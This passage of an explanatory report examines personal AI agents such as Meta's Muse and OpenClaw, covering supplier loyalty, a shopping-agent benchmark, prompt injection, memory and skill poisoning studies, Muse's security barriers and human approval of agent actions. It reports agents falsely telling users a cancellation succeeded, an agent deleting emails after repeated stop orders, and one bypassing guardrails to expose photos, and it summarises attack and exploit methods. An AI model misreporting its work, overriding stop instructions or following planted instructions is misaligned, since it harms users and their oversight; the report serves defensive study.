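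Liu created 192 of these situations and ran each ten times, once without pressure and nine times with a single change, such as a countdown timer or a "sponsored" label. Any consistent difference in behaviour therefore comes from that change. Liu set some of the bookings aside for development and reported results for the other 1,510.

An agent succeeded only if it got everything right, from the choice of option to the final report. The 17 open-weight models succeeded in between 2 and 82 per cent of the bookings. A simple rule-based program succeeded in all of them without asking the user any unnecessary questions, so the tasks were possible. The more successful models tended to ask fewer unnecessary questions, partly because the smallest models got stuck and repeated themselves.

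Forms that requested unnecessary information caused the most harm. Without pressure, agents gave the service a detail it didn't need in 2.4 per cent of bookings. When the form had two extra fields marked "recommended", they did so in 58 per cent, and in 24 per cent the detail was sensitive, such as income or a passport number. When fake reviews instructed AI assistants to provide personal details, the agents disclosed at least one in 41 per cent of attempts.

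Sponsored labels and countdown timers made little difference. Agents bought the bait in 11 per cent of ordinary bookings, 12 per cent of those with a sponsored label, and 14 per cent of those with a timer. This may not hold for everyday shopping, because Liu's users wanted the cheapest option that qualified and every price was visible. Liu notes that CAVEAT, another test of AI shoppers, found that sponsorship and similar cues made agents choose the best product far less often. Real users often make vague requests, such as "a nice hotel", which leave the agent more open to influence.

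In the cancellation tests, agents accepted a discount or a pause instead of cancelling in 168 of 1,343 attempts, all of them by four models. When the user had included a sentence ruling out special offers in advance, this happened in none of 1,343 attempts.

Across both versions, 440 attempts to cancel failed, and in 184 of these the agent told the user it had succeeded. Nine of the 17 models cancelled every time. The smallest model, with 0.8 billion parameters, made 108 of the false reports, but several larger models also made some. Users who received these reports would have kept paying for subscriptions they thought were cancelled.

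Liu tried several remedies on two of the models. A checklist of the rules raised their success rates by 9 and 5 percentage points. Hiding advertisements, reviews and optional form fields from the agent raised them by 5 and 4 points. Neither came close to fixing the problem. Agents had been told to ask the user before submitting a detail the service needed, but they often submitted it without asking, and no filter on the website can prevent that.

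The results probably overstate how often the best agents of late 2026 would fail. Liu tested no proprietary models and turned off or reduced extended reasoning in models that had it. In the two model families tested at several sizes, larger models usually did better. However, DECEPTICON, which tests agents against manipulative web design, found that larger models were easier to manipulate, so greater ability may not be enough to prevent these failures.

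The website is the only adversary in SovereignPA-Bench. The agent is given no secret preference, so the benchmark doesn't test for a supplier that works against its own user. A model could score 100 per cent, and its supplier could later add an instruction to favour a partner's hotels.

### Changing the user's mind

An agent that talks to its user all day could also influence what the user wants. Rosenberg (2026), a virtual reality pioneer, argues that people are wrong to think of such agents as tools. A bicycle makes its rider faster but leaves the rider in control. An agent in a pair of glasses also watches how its wearer reacts and adjusts what it tells them next, so the agent and the wearer influence each other.

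For example, a woman's smart glasses might detect that she has slowed down outside a shop. Her agent says the coat in the window would suit her and, when she keeps walking, adds that it is half price. A sponsor may have paid for both remarks, but she hears them in the same voice that gave her good directions a minute earlier.

Rosenberg wants a ban on agents that adapt to people's reactions to talk them into things they haven't asked for help with. He would allow this kind of influence only for medical, health and educational purposes, and only when people have asked for help and opted in. He also wants agents to disclose when they speak for a sponsor, though he would prefer to outlaw conversational advertising altogether.

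Such an agent's influence probably depends on what it is trying to change. A slight political slant in everyday conversations might have little effect, because people also hear other views and often hold their own firmly. Most people care less about which coat they buy, so the agent could probably sway that choice more easily.

Disclosure might not protect people much. An agent that admitted to having a sponsor could still make a very good case for the coat.

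For many purposes, a disloyal supplier wouldn't need to persuade anyone. The agent that paid $450 instead of $425 did so without changing its user's mind. Persuasion is therefore only part of the risk from agents that act, and it becomes a smaller part as people delegate more.

### The duty of loyalty

In American law, an agent is a person who agrees to act for someone else, called the principal, and under the principal's control. Agents owe the principal a duty of loyalty, so everything they do in that role must be for the principal's benefit. Riedl and Desai give the example of an agent who has $10,000 to buy 100 widgets and finds them for $9,000. The agent may not charge the principal $10,000 and keep the difference, even if nobody thought to forbid it. The duty exists partly because principals can't foresee everything they would need to forbid.

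A loyal agent doesn't always choose the lowest price. Suppose a principal will pay up to $100 to get a document delivered by ten the next morning. An agent may choose a $95 courier over the $75 post office if the courier seems more reliable. Likewise, an AI agent that paid $450 instead of $425 might have been loyal if the more expensive seller had a better returns policy, but it was disloyal because it chose that seller to benefit its supplier.

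The duty is hard to apply directly to software. A court can make a disloyal human agent pay, but an AI agent has no money to lose and never agreed to the duty. Riedl and Desai want developers to treat loyalty as part of alignment and adopt it as a best practice. *AI Loyalty* (2020), by Anthony Aguirre, Gaia Dempsey, Harry Surden and Peter Reiner, similarly proposes that designers minimize an AI system's conflicts of interest, disclose any that remain, and put users' interests first. It discusses ways to achieve this, ranging from market forces to strong regulation.

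A legal duty would be firmer than a best practice, and it would make most sense to place it on the supplier, which decides how the agent behaves and can pay damages. But a strict duty might rule out free agents that earn commissions from sellers, which would hurt people who can't afford a subscription. One compromise would be to let AI agents take commissions if the user knows and agrees, as human agents often can. The agent could show the commission next to each recommendation. Disclosing it only in the terms of service would be a poor substitute, since hardly anybody would read it or remember it when choosing a hotel.

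### Meta's incentives

Meta has more reason than most suppliers to let sellers influence its agent. Daly quotes its annual report, in which Meta states that "substantially all" of its revenue comes from advertising. He adds that Meta expects to spend $130–145 billion on capital investment in 2026 and that its free cash flow has dropped to $784 million, so Meta will be under pressure to make money from Muse. Sceptics see personal superintelligence as new branding for the old advertising business, according to The Next Web's *Mark Zuckerberg’s ‘personal superintelligence’ pitch lands as a Rorschach test*.

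Meta has tried to answer this suspicion by promising that Muse doesn't share people's conversations, or the data on its virtual machine, with Meta's advertising systems. The promise is specific enough for a regulator to enforce. *Meta's new motto* (Fried, 2026) describes the company's emphasis on privacy as a major shift for a business built on customer data. In 2019 Meta agreed to pay a $5 billion penalty for violating an earlier privacy order, so it has broken such commitments before, and doing so can be expensive.

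The promise still leaves gaps. If Muse buys a pair of shoes, the shop itself may report the sale to Meta, as many online shops do to measure how well their advertisements work. Meta could also charge sellers for a better place among Muse's suggestions without technically breaking its promise, because that wouldn't require sending private data to the advertising systems. Neither TIME nor Daly reports that Meta does this.

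The temptation may grow if Muse succeeds, because people whose agents shop for them will see fewer advertisements and Meta may want another way to charge sellers. Subscriptions create the opposite incentive, since a paying customer who feels cheated can cancel. But Meta says the free version does most of what people need, so most users will probably never pay. The planned private mode won't remove the conflict either, because an agent can favour a partner's hotel without sending Meta any information.

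Meta's board, which is to approve the safety criteria for releases, offers limited protection. Daly points out that Zuckerberg holds a majority of the voting power, so he controls who sits on it. In addition, the criteria concern safety, and a model that sometimes recommends an overpriced hotel could easily meet them.

Founder control extends beyond Meta. Zuckerberg writes that the chief executives of all the leading labs have extensive authority over releases. The Information reports, in a headline above Wingfield's *Why I’m Keeping Meta’s Muse on a Short Leash*, that Anthropic wants to give seven of its co-founders special voting control before it goes public. But Anthropic doesn't depend on advertising, so its founders would have less to gain from steering what people buy.

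### Auditing live agents

Auditors could test the agents that people use by opening many new accounts, making the same request from each, and comparing how often the agent picks a seller before and after that seller makes a deal with the supplier. They could also track similar sellers that made no deal, to separate the effect of the deal from ordinary price changes.

An audit could even detect the 3 per cent overcharge on hotels that no single traveller would notice. Suppose the prices of comparable rooms have a standard deviation of 15 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 3 per cent difference in average price, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the auditors would need this many searches in each group:

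n ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (15/3)² ≈ 392

They wouldn't have to pay for the rooms, because Muse asks for approval before it makes a purchase.

Tests that use new accounts could miss a supplier steering long-term users based on what the agent knows about them. Volunteers could help by giving auditors their exported files and Muse's record of its actions. Auditors would also have to disguise their tests, in case the agent or its supplier treated auditors differently from ordinary customers.

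Tests of this kind can show that an agent favours a seller, but not always why. As with the $95 courier, there may be an innocent explanation. To find out, auditors would need the supplier's contracts with sellers, dated copies of its instructions to the agent, and records of what it rewarded in training. Companies rarely publish all of this, but governments can sometimes demand it. MadRobot's *Montana leads a multi-state probe into Meta’s Muse AI agent* (2026) describes an investigation, led by Montana's attorney general, Austin Knudsen, into reports that Muse profiled users and exposed data such as bank balances. If the investigators obtain Meta's internal records, they could find evidence about whether Muse serves its users or Meta that outside tests would miss.

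Such records would matter even more for a superintelligent agent. An auditor can compare a hotel bill with other hotels' prices, but may have no better judgement against which to check the agent's advice to leave a job or sue a neighbour.

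## Can outsiders take over someone's agent?

Outsiders can take over an agent even if its supplier is honest. A thief who steals a password usually gets into one account, but one who takes over a personal AI extension may get the user's mail, calendar, shopping and payments together, plus the agent's notes on whom the user trusts. Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *Meta Muse already has a majorly worrying zero-day security issue* that the security researcher Patrick Wardle considers agents valuable targets because an attacker can use the agents' existing privileges instead of writing malware.

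According to *Meta patched Muse's zero-day, but security teams still lack visibility* (Columbus, 2026), Wardle showed less than two weeks after Muse's launch that malware already running on a Mac could take over the user's Muse session. Wardle then used the session to get the location of an iPhone linked to the same agent. Meta fixed the flaw within a day.

An attacker could also influence what the user sees. Someone whose agent summarizes their mail may never open the original messages, so they could miss a fraud warning from their bank if the attacker made the agent leave it out. In the car sale, the attacker could have the agent present an accomplice's low offer as the best one.

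### Instructions hidden in ordinary text

In a prompt injection, someone plants text in something an agent reads, and the agent takes it for an instruction. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to summarize a web page. The page contains hidden instructions to reveal other information the agent holds, and the agent may follow them.

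This can happen because the user's request, the program's standing instructions and the contents of the page all reach the model as text. Developers train models to treat these differently, but the training doesn't always work. An attacker can easily try thousands of wordings, and a wording that works on one user's agent will probably work on others that run the same model. The fake reviews in SovereignPA-Bench were prompt injections, and they often worked on open-weight models. According to Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report*, the model family behind Muse is also susceptible to prompt injection when it works as an agent.

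Simon Willison, the programmer who tried Qwen at home, has a simple test for when prompt injection can lead to stolen data. An agent is at risk if it has all of these:

1. access to private data
2. exposure to content that an attacker could have written
3. a way to send information out

Removing any one of them prevents this kind of theft, but not every kind of harm. An agent that can delete files could still destroy them without sending anything out.

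Useful agents tend to meet all three conditions. An agent that books a hotel needs the user's details, reads pages that strangers wrote, and submits a form. An agent with access only to email also meets them, because the inbox is private, anyone can send a message to it, and the agent can reply. MITRE (2026), an American non-profit that catalogues attacks on computer systems, found that a single OpenClaw agent takes in untrusted material and carries out powerful actions, using the same memory for both.

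A designer can reduce the risk by dividing the work among agents. One agent might read the hotel's reviews without access to the user's data and return only a score from one to five. Planted text could still distort the score, but it couldn't extract a passport number. This works less well for open-ended requests. If a parent tells an agent to do whatever the school's letter asks, the agent has to take instructions from the letter, so it needs some way to distinguish a request for a signed form from a request for bank details.

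### OpenClaw's early record

MITRE investigated four OpenClaw security cases dated between 25 January and 3 February 2026. In the first, a researcher found hundreds of control panels on the public internet that were open to strangers. The researcher could read the passwords for connected apps and give the agents orders by chat, without having to trick them with clever wording.

Researchers were also behind the other cases. One published a harmful add-on skill and exploited weaknesses in the marketplace to make it look trustworthy, and its download count passed 4,000 within an hour. Another found that if an owner clicked a malicious link just once, an attacker could turn off the agent's requests for confirmation and run commands on the owner's computer. The security company HiddenLayer showed that a web page could plant lasting instructions in an agent, making it follow further commands from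 a remote server.

Criminals were already using skills, which are small packages of instructions, sometimes with program code, that teach an agent a new job. Most users get them from a public marketplace called ClawHub. *From Automation to Infection* (2026), by the malware-scanning service VirusTotal, describes hundreds of skills with malicious characteristics. Some were just carelessly made, but one publisher had uploaded 314 skills, all malicious, that posed as tools such as finance trackers and software updaters. One of them went undetected by any antivirus program because the package contained almost no code. Its set-up instructions told users to install another program, which on a Mac stole passwords and cryptocurrency wallets.

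Published totals vary widely, partly because they count different things. *ClawdPwned*, an audit of the marketplace, found far fewer malicious skills than VirusTotal did. Wang, Ba and colleagues cite a much larger survey by Cisco, which looked for vulnerabilities. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) cites the news site HackMag for the number of OpenClaw installations.

| What was counted | Date | Result |
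|---|---|---|
| Exposed control panels (MITRE) | 25 January 2026 | Hundreds |
| Skills with malicious characteristics (VirusTotal) | 2 February 2026 | Hundreds out of 3,016 |
| Skills that are likely malicious (*ClawdPwned*) | Early 2026 | 49 out of 2,556 |
| Installations (HackMag) | By April 2026 | More than 220,000 |
| Skills with at least one vulnerability (Cisco) | By May 2026 | 26% of about 31,000 |

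The busiest publisher in VirusTotal's scan accounts for about a tenth of the skills scanned, while *ClawdPwned* puts the malicious share at 1.9 per cent. Its auditors may have used a stricter definition of "malicious", or the marketplace may have contained different skills when they looked. Cisco's figure is higher because it counts vulnerabilities, which are usually honest mistakes that an attacker could exploit.

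The figure of 220,000 installations is the easiest to misread. Wang, Tu and colleagues describe them as "deployed", but HackMag describes them in its headline as exposed to the internet. An exposed installation may still require a password, so the figure doesn't mean strangers could control 220,000 agents. None of these counts shows how safe the marketplace is in December 2026.

### Tampering with what an agent keeps

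An attack can outlast the web page or message that delivered it if it changes the agent's persistent state. Wang, Tu and colleagues sort OpenClaw's state into knowledge (its memories), identity (its persona, rules and profile of the user) and capability (its skills, including any programs they contain).

In April 2026 they tested what happens when an attacker poisons each kind. They ran OpenClaw on a small Mac connected to Gmail, the computer's files and the payment service Stripe, which they kept in test mode so that no real money moved. They chose 12 harmful outcomes, such as emailing a passport scan to a stranger or refunding every recent customer. In most tests they altered the agent's state in one session and sent the request meant to trigger the harm in another. An attack counted as successful only if the agent acted without asking for confirmation.

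The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded, averaged over five runs.

| What was poisoned | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.0 | 25.0 | 36.7 | 26.7 | 24.6 |
| Knowledge | 44.2 | 80.8 | 83.3 | 89.2 | 74.4 |
| Identity | 33.1 | 63.1 | 75.4 | 85.4 | 64.3 |
| Capability | 55.4 | 57.7 | 71.5 | 88.5 | 68.3 |

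In one test, the agent would normally have asked before refunding a batch of payments, but after the attacker added a false note that such refunds were a habit, it responded to a request for "the usual refund pass" by issuing them without asking. In another, the attacker listed their own web address in the user's profile as a backup location. The agent still treated the user's login details as sensitive, but it sent them to the attacker because it treated the address as approved by the user. Otto's twin made a similar mistake when he walked to the wrong street because his notebook was wrong.

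The researchers were mainly measuring the damage an attacker could do after gaining access to the agent, so these rates don't show how often a hostile web page would succeed. They sent their poisoning messages through Telegram, the same kind of chat channel an owner would use, and installed the harmful skills themselves. A real attacker would first have to reach the agent or trick its owner into installing something.

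The weakness lies partly in the model and partly in the agent's structure, although Wang, Tu and colleagues attribute it to the structure and not to any particular model. Opus 4.6 followed harmful written instructions in skills in only 3.3 per cent of tests, but harmful programs inside skills succeeded every time because it ran them without reading them. Better models may get better at rejecting suspicious text, and developers have released stronger models since April, so the rates for text are probably lower now. But a model's judgement doesn't help with a program it never reads, so the agent program would have to inspect the code first or run it where it can't do much damage.

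The researchers also tested several defences on Sonnet 4.5. The strongest was a security skill that made the agent go through a checklist before acting, including whether the user intended the action and whether it could be undone. It cut the success rate of knowledge attacks to 17.5 per cent and of identity attacks to 9.2 per cent, but capability attacks still succeeded 63.8 per cent of the time.

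Another measure was to instruct agents to wait for the owner's approval before changing their memory or identity files. Across the four models, the share of malicious changes that got through fell from 87 to 5 per cent, a reduction of 94 per cent, although the paper's abstract gives 97 per cent. The share of legitimate changes that got through, such as saving a contact's details, fell almost as sharply, from 100 to about 6 per cent.

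This may be more of a trade-off between security and the owner's time than between security and learning, which is how the paper treats it. An update still waiting for approval presumably counted as blocked, and a real owner could have approved it. But an owner who has to approve dozens of small notes a day may stop reading them.

### Comparing versions of OpenClaw

Several Chinese companies offer their own versions of OpenClaw. A second study from April, *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026), tested five of these versions and the original. Its 205 test cases covered the stages of a break-in, from scouting a network to sending out stolen data.

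| Program | Supplier | All attacks that succeeded | Attempts to send data out that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxClaw | MiniMax | 16.0% | 0% |
| OpenClaw | OpenClaw project | 19.4% | 0% |
| ArkClaw | Volcano Engine | 29.6% | 13.3% |
| KimiClaw | Moonshot AI | 40.8% | 0% |
| AutoClaw | Zhipu AI | 49.5% | 13.3% |
| QClaw | Tencent | 54.9% | 80.0% |

This study measures how often agents carry out high-risk instructions, while *Your Agent, Their Asset* measures what happens after someone poisons their state, so the percentages aren't comparable. The table also isn't a fair ranking of the programs, because they ran on different models. For example, QClaw used Claude Sonnet 4, while OpenClaw used GPT-5.4 mini.

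With the same model, Kimi K2.5, OpenClaw carried out 8.3 per cent of the instructions to spread to other computers, and KimiClaw carried out 66.7 per cent. The program around the model can therefore make a large difference, although the percentages suggest there were only about a dozen such cases.

The overall rates probably exaggerate the danger. Agents most often carried out instructions to explore, such as listing files or checking network settings. Attackers use these steps to prepare, but people also use them for ordinary network repairs, so an agent that always refused would be much less useful. A low score doesn't always mean an agent is safe, either. MaxClaw was relatively poor at carrying out complicated attacks with many steps, so some of its apparent safety may come from lack of skill.

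### How Muse limits the damage

Meta designed Muse assuming that attackers will sometimes fool the agent. *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026) describes several barriers. Each user gets a separate virtual machine in Meta's cloud, and the agent runs in a closed compartment inside it. The stored passwords and a second system, called Sentinel, sit outside that compartment. Other models check the main model's inputs and outputs for signs of prompt injection.

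The separate machine is meant to stop a hijacked agent from reaching other people's data. It doesn't protect the user whose agent was hijacked, and it works only if an attacker can't break out of it. *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse ‘VM Escape' Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch* (Koebler, 2026) reports that one flaw could have let anyone with a Muse account get into sensitive internal Meta databases.

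Sentinel deals with the third condition in Willison's test, the ability to send information out. Meta says nothing Muse does reaches the internet unless Sentinel approves it, and that Sentinel asks the user when it needs permission. This should stop an agent from quietly sending private files to an unknown server. It is less useful when a harmful action resembles a normal one. If a user asks Muse to send an invoice to a customer, and an attacker has changed the bank account number on it, the email may look ordinary.

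Users can also approve things they shouldn't. The Straits Times' *Meta bolsters Muse safety warning after security vulnerability found, The Information reports* describes a flaw that could have given an attacker access to a user's virtual machine, including emails and files. The attack worked only if the user asked Muse to process a link to a malicious page and then pressed "allow" on a security notice. Meta first rated the flaw at the third-highest of five severity levels. According to Asianet Newsable's *META Stock Drops 3.4%*, it later lowered the rating. Meta responded to the flaw by making the notice more prominent. That will help some people, but others will press "allow" on almost anything to get a task done.

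Hiding passwords from the agent prevents it from revealing them. Using a one-time card number for each purchase similarly keeps the agent from revealing the user's real card number. Neither measure prevents misuse of an account the agent is already allowed to use. An agent that can send email without seeing the password can also send email for an attacker, unless Sentinel or the user stops it.

An agent with access to email can also see the login codes that many services send there. Muse filters these codes out of the messages its agent reads, but a researcher found a way around the filter. According to eWEEK's *Meta Muse $300,000 Bug Bounty Security Flaw Explained*, Meta paid $90,000 for that discovery and another $90,000 for a web page that got Muse to do things its safeguards should have blocked. Meta says its detectors now catch the second attack and 100 variations of it, but it hasn't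 published independent tests or said how often the detectors block harmless pages.

### When the barriers failed together

On 20 November 2026, the security company NebuSec described an attack that got past most of these defences. TechRadar's *Meta Muse can be hacked to access user private chats* explains that the attack began when Muse processed a single malicious web page. The researchers could run their own code in the agent's compartment, send the user's conversations and memories to an outside server, and change those memories. They then broke out of the compartment and reached the stored login details.

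According to Cornelißen (2026), in *Meta Muse*, the conversations and memories left without the user being asked for approval. The attack didn't reach anyone else's machine in this test. NebuSec said Meta had fixed the flaws before publication and that no real users were affected, though Meta had not publicly confirmed this by 22 November.

NebuSec relied heavily on ordinary software flaws, so a model better at spotting planted instructions might not have stopped the attack. It also used an automated system to develop part of the attack. As such systems improve, both attackers and companies that check their own software will need less time and skill to find similar flaws.

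By 2 November, Meta had paid about $1.2 million for 64 valid findings from more than 630 submissions. The largest payment, $300,000, was for a flaw that exposed employees' conversations and access tokens on test machines about four months before launch. The findings show that Muse had many weaknesses, but Meta often fixes them quickly, and a repair to its servers protects every user at once.

### What Meta's staff found

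Meta delayed Muse's launch from April to make the agent more secure. Vishal Shah, who runs AI products at Meta, told Reuters that the extra work had allowed the company to "hit the minimum bar" for releasing it. The Reuters report, carried by Arab News, also describes internal posts by employees who were testing Muse as late as launch week.

One employee asked Muse to identify the toys in pictures from a child's birthday party, and the agent got around its guardrails and exposed personal iCloud photos. Another asked it to watch for tickets that sell out quickly, but it stopped refreshing the page after about 15 minutes and sometimes turned off the monitoring for no apparent reason. A third was delighted with its help organizing a three-week honeymoon in Indonesia.

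These are individual reports, so they don't show how often Muse fails, and none describes an attack. The photo incident still matters for security because if an agent will get around a guardrail to complete a harmless task, an attacker may be able to give it a task that leads it to do the same. The failed ticket watch would have been more serious if the user had asked Muse to watch for suspicious payments, because they might have thought they were protected when they weren't.

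### Private mode

Meta's planned private mode is meant to stop Meta itself from reading a user's data. Company policy currently limits what employees can see, according to *Zuckerberg's Persistent Assistant*. Private mode would replace that policy with encryption, using a key that Meta doesn't hold. Zuckerberg said that Meta had recruited Moxie Marlinspike, the founder of the encrypted messaging service Signal, to design the mode.

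Encrypting stored files is fairly easy, but a computer usually has to decrypt data before working on it, and whoever runs the computer could read it then. Systems designed to prevent this often use a processor that keeps memory encrypted and decrypts the data only inside the chip. Before the user's phone releases the key, it checks a signed statement from the chip about which software is running. The user then has to trust the chip's maker and the approved software, but not every administrator at the data centre. Meta may use a different design.

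If private mode works, it should protect users from curious employees and from thieves who copy Meta's stored data. It would also limit what Meta could hand over to a government. But Muse currently sends some data out of the virtual machine for the model to process. The computers that run the model would need similar protection, or Meta might still be able to read that data.

Private mode wouldn't stop prompt injection. The agent has to read the user's data to do its work, so an attacker who controls the agent may be able to read it too. Private mode could also make attacks harder to investigate, because Meta's engineers couldn't examine a hijacked agent's records without the user's help.

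Private mode doesn't appear to have launched by early December 2026. It was missing from the version Meta released in September, and Blaze Media's *This cute new personal assistant can help run your life* (2026) still described it as a future option on 5 October. Meta has promised to publish the design and submit it to independent audits but has given no date for either.

### What would show that the problem is solved

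Agents read so much that even a small failure rate could cause many thefts. Suppose that an agent reads 200 items a day that strangers could have written, that one in 10,000 of them is hostile, and that one hostile item in 100 succeeds. The expected number of successful attacks per user each year is

200 × 365 × 1/10,000 × 1/100 = 0.073

For Muse's 4 million users, that would be about 292,000 successful attacks a year, even with defences that stop 99 per cent of attempts. Reducing this to one successful attack a year for every 10,000 users would require defences that let through only about one hostile item in 73,000. These figures are based on guesses, but they give a sense of how reliable an agent would have to be.

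Testers would need to see about 219,000 independent attacks all fail to be 95 per cent confident that the rate was that low. Automated testing could run that many, but the results would be much weaker evidence if the tests only varied last year's attacks, because real attackers study a defence and change their methods.

An agent would be more secure if the barriers around it protected the user even when a trick fooled the model. Independent testers could test this by taking control of an agent and then trying to steal private data, spend money or change its lasting memories. If they repeatedly failed, users would have good reason to trust the barriers. Muse's design aims for something like this kind of protection, but NebuSec's attack shows that Meta had not achieved it.

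The same tests would have to measure how much useful work the agent still does. An agent that never changes its memory is hard to poison, but it can't remember that its user has moved house. Users would also need a way to recover from successful attacks. MITRE found that OpenClaw stored text from websites, commands from the user and the output of skills in the same way, without recording how much to trust each one. If an agent recorded where each memory came from, its user could delete everything from a malicious page without losing years of other notes.

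These tests would need repeating with each stronger generation of models. A superintelligent agent would probably recognize most of the tricks that fool present agents, but attackers might also have superintelligent help, and a hijacked agent could do far more damage before its user noticed. Bounties could provide some continuing evidence of how secure agents are. Meta offers up to $130,000 for a prompt injection that affects a single user. If it raised that reward substantially and skilled researchers still couldn't claim it for a year or more, the defences would probably be much better than they are now.

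## Can a person stay in charge of a more capable agent?

An agent that is loyal to its user and hasn't been hacked can still do something the user has told it not to do. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked her OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she said so. It began deleting messages. At 6:00 pm she asked what it was doing, at 6:01 she told it not to do that, and at 6:02 and 6:03 she ordered it to stop, according to a screenshot described by Willison (2026). The agent kept deleting messages until she ran to the computer that hosted it and stopped it there.

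The instruction had worked on a small test inbox. Yue thought her real inbox was so large that the program condensed the conversation to make room and lost her instruction in the process, but she wasn't sure this was the full explanation. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she had already deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find, and thought she might have missed one.

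Either way, the only thing protecting Yue's mail was an instruction the model had to remember and obey. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, points out that such an instruction is not necessarily enforced. If the agent program had refused to delete anything until Yue pressed a button, the model could have forgotten the instruction without doing any harm.

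*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) argues that people must be able both to find unwanted behaviour and to react to it effectively. Yue found it within minutes because the agent posted each command in the chat, but she couldn't react effectively from her phone. With a faster and more capable agent, finding unwanted behaviour becomes harder than reacting to it.

### The arithmetic of approval

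The obvious remedy is a button for every important action. Suppose an agent takes 3,000 actions a day, 2 per cent of them need the user's consent, and each decision takes a minute:

3,000 × 0.02 × 1 minute = 60 minutes a day

An hour a day of approvals might be acceptable for an agent that does several hours of work. But someone with ten such agents, or one that worked ten times as fast, would spend ten hours a day on approvals. To get back to an hour, they would have to make each decision in six seconds or review only 0.2 per cent of the actions.

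These numbers are only illustrative, and two of them make the user's task look easier than it is. A minute is enough time to approve a hotel booking but not to understand a contract, and more capable agents will bring their users more contracts. The calculation also assumes that something has already picked out the right 60 actions. Checking all 3,000 would take 50 hours, so a machine has to choose which ones the user sees, and the user never hears about an action that it wrongly treats as harmless.

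Unlike someone employed to supervise an agent, the user also has other things to do. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) notes that the same person has to use the agent for their own goal while judging its accuracy, its safety and the possible consequences of each step.

### What people approve

People who approve actions all day tend to stop reading them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approve 97 per cent of the requests they see. By itself, that figure is weak evidence of inattention, because a perfectly careful user would approve 99 per cent of requests if 99 in 100 were harmless.

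Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Partway through each session, one request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 per cent when the command came early in a session and about 5 per cent when it came after 50 or more requests. The testers were in an artificial environment and had nothing of their own to lose, so people guarding their own savings would probably do better. But someone who approves 60 actions a day would go past 50 requests every day.

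Yan's study is closer to everyday use of a personal agent. In it, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent's 18 actions over a simulated day, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused each action, a second left these decisions to an AI, and a third set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

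The group that wrote standing rules blocked the smallest share of unrequested actions, even though one rule can settle hundreds of later decisions. Yan's counts imply that this group stopped about 40 per cent, compared with about 54 per cent for the AI and 60 per cent for people who judged every action. Even the most successful group therefore let through about two in five. The participants who wrote rules had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put most decisions off until later, and then they usually said yes. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went through, 133 had a user's approval. Not all of these approvals were necessarily mistakes, since some participants may have welcomed the extra help.

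Other users turn the requests off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) studied 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that automatic approval had contributed to 80 of them. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. The reports can't show how risky automatic approval is, because people don't usually file one when it goes well.

A fall in scrutiny can also be reasonable. In *Habituation at the Gate* (2026), people who reviewed code written by agents approved more of it over time and wrote 28 per cent fewer comments. The paper argues that habit explains this better than earned trust, because reviewers who had only grown more confident would have kept inspecting as closely. That seems too strict, because an agent's good record is a fair reason to inspect its work less. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust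 in Anthropic's Claude Code* describes experienced users who let the agent run without approving each step but interrupt it more often when something looks wrong. They may be better supervisors than beginners who routinely approve every step.

But this approach depends on problems being visible. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested 36 people on programming tasks with an agent whose code was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken, and sometimes had a hidden defect that passed the available checks. Participants readily spotted the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects while feeling highly confident, and some misread evidence of a defect they had seen. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) found that professional developers take shortcuts that can lead to the same mistake, such as treating a passed test as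 a guarantee that the code is correct.

### Letting a second AI approve

In Anthropic's experiment, an automated check blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands, and its block rate did not fall as sessions grew longer. It blocked 800 that the testers had approved, while the testers blocked six that it had allowed. Requiring approval from both would therefore have stopped 943 dangerous commands, compared with 937 for the automated check alone. If an agent attempted one dangerous action a day, a user who performed like the testers would miss about 315 a year, and the automated check would miss about 40.

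Anthropic sells the product it was testing, but bias from that interest is unlikely to account for a gap this large. In August 2026 Anthropic made the automated check the default for most Claude Code subscribers, and in October it announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps.

The check is weaker when the danger depends on what the user meant. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of the check missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, if a user asks an agent to "clean up" a project, a checker may treat that as permission to delete work the user wanted to keep.

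Users know better than any checker what they meant, so they should decide for themselves whether an agent's actions match it. They seem to judge this better when they see a whole plan. Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans it shows them but only 3 per cent of individual requests. Reviewing ten plans a day at three minutes each would take half an hour, however many actions each plan contained. If the program also held deletions and payments for a day before finalising them, the user could undo many of the mistakes that got through.

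Plans don't guarantee that a person stays in charge. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), several software practitioners described agents that stayed within their permissions but did more than anyone had asked.

The second AI, which checks the agent, also needs to be trustworthy. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from the checker so that the agent can't talk it into a bad decision. But if both models come from one company, they may share blind spots. A checker far less capable than the agent may not understand what it is reviewing, and if the two are equally capable, the user needs a reason to trust the checker. Relying on a checker may be sensible, but it means the user has delegated part of their control.

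### Working around a restriction

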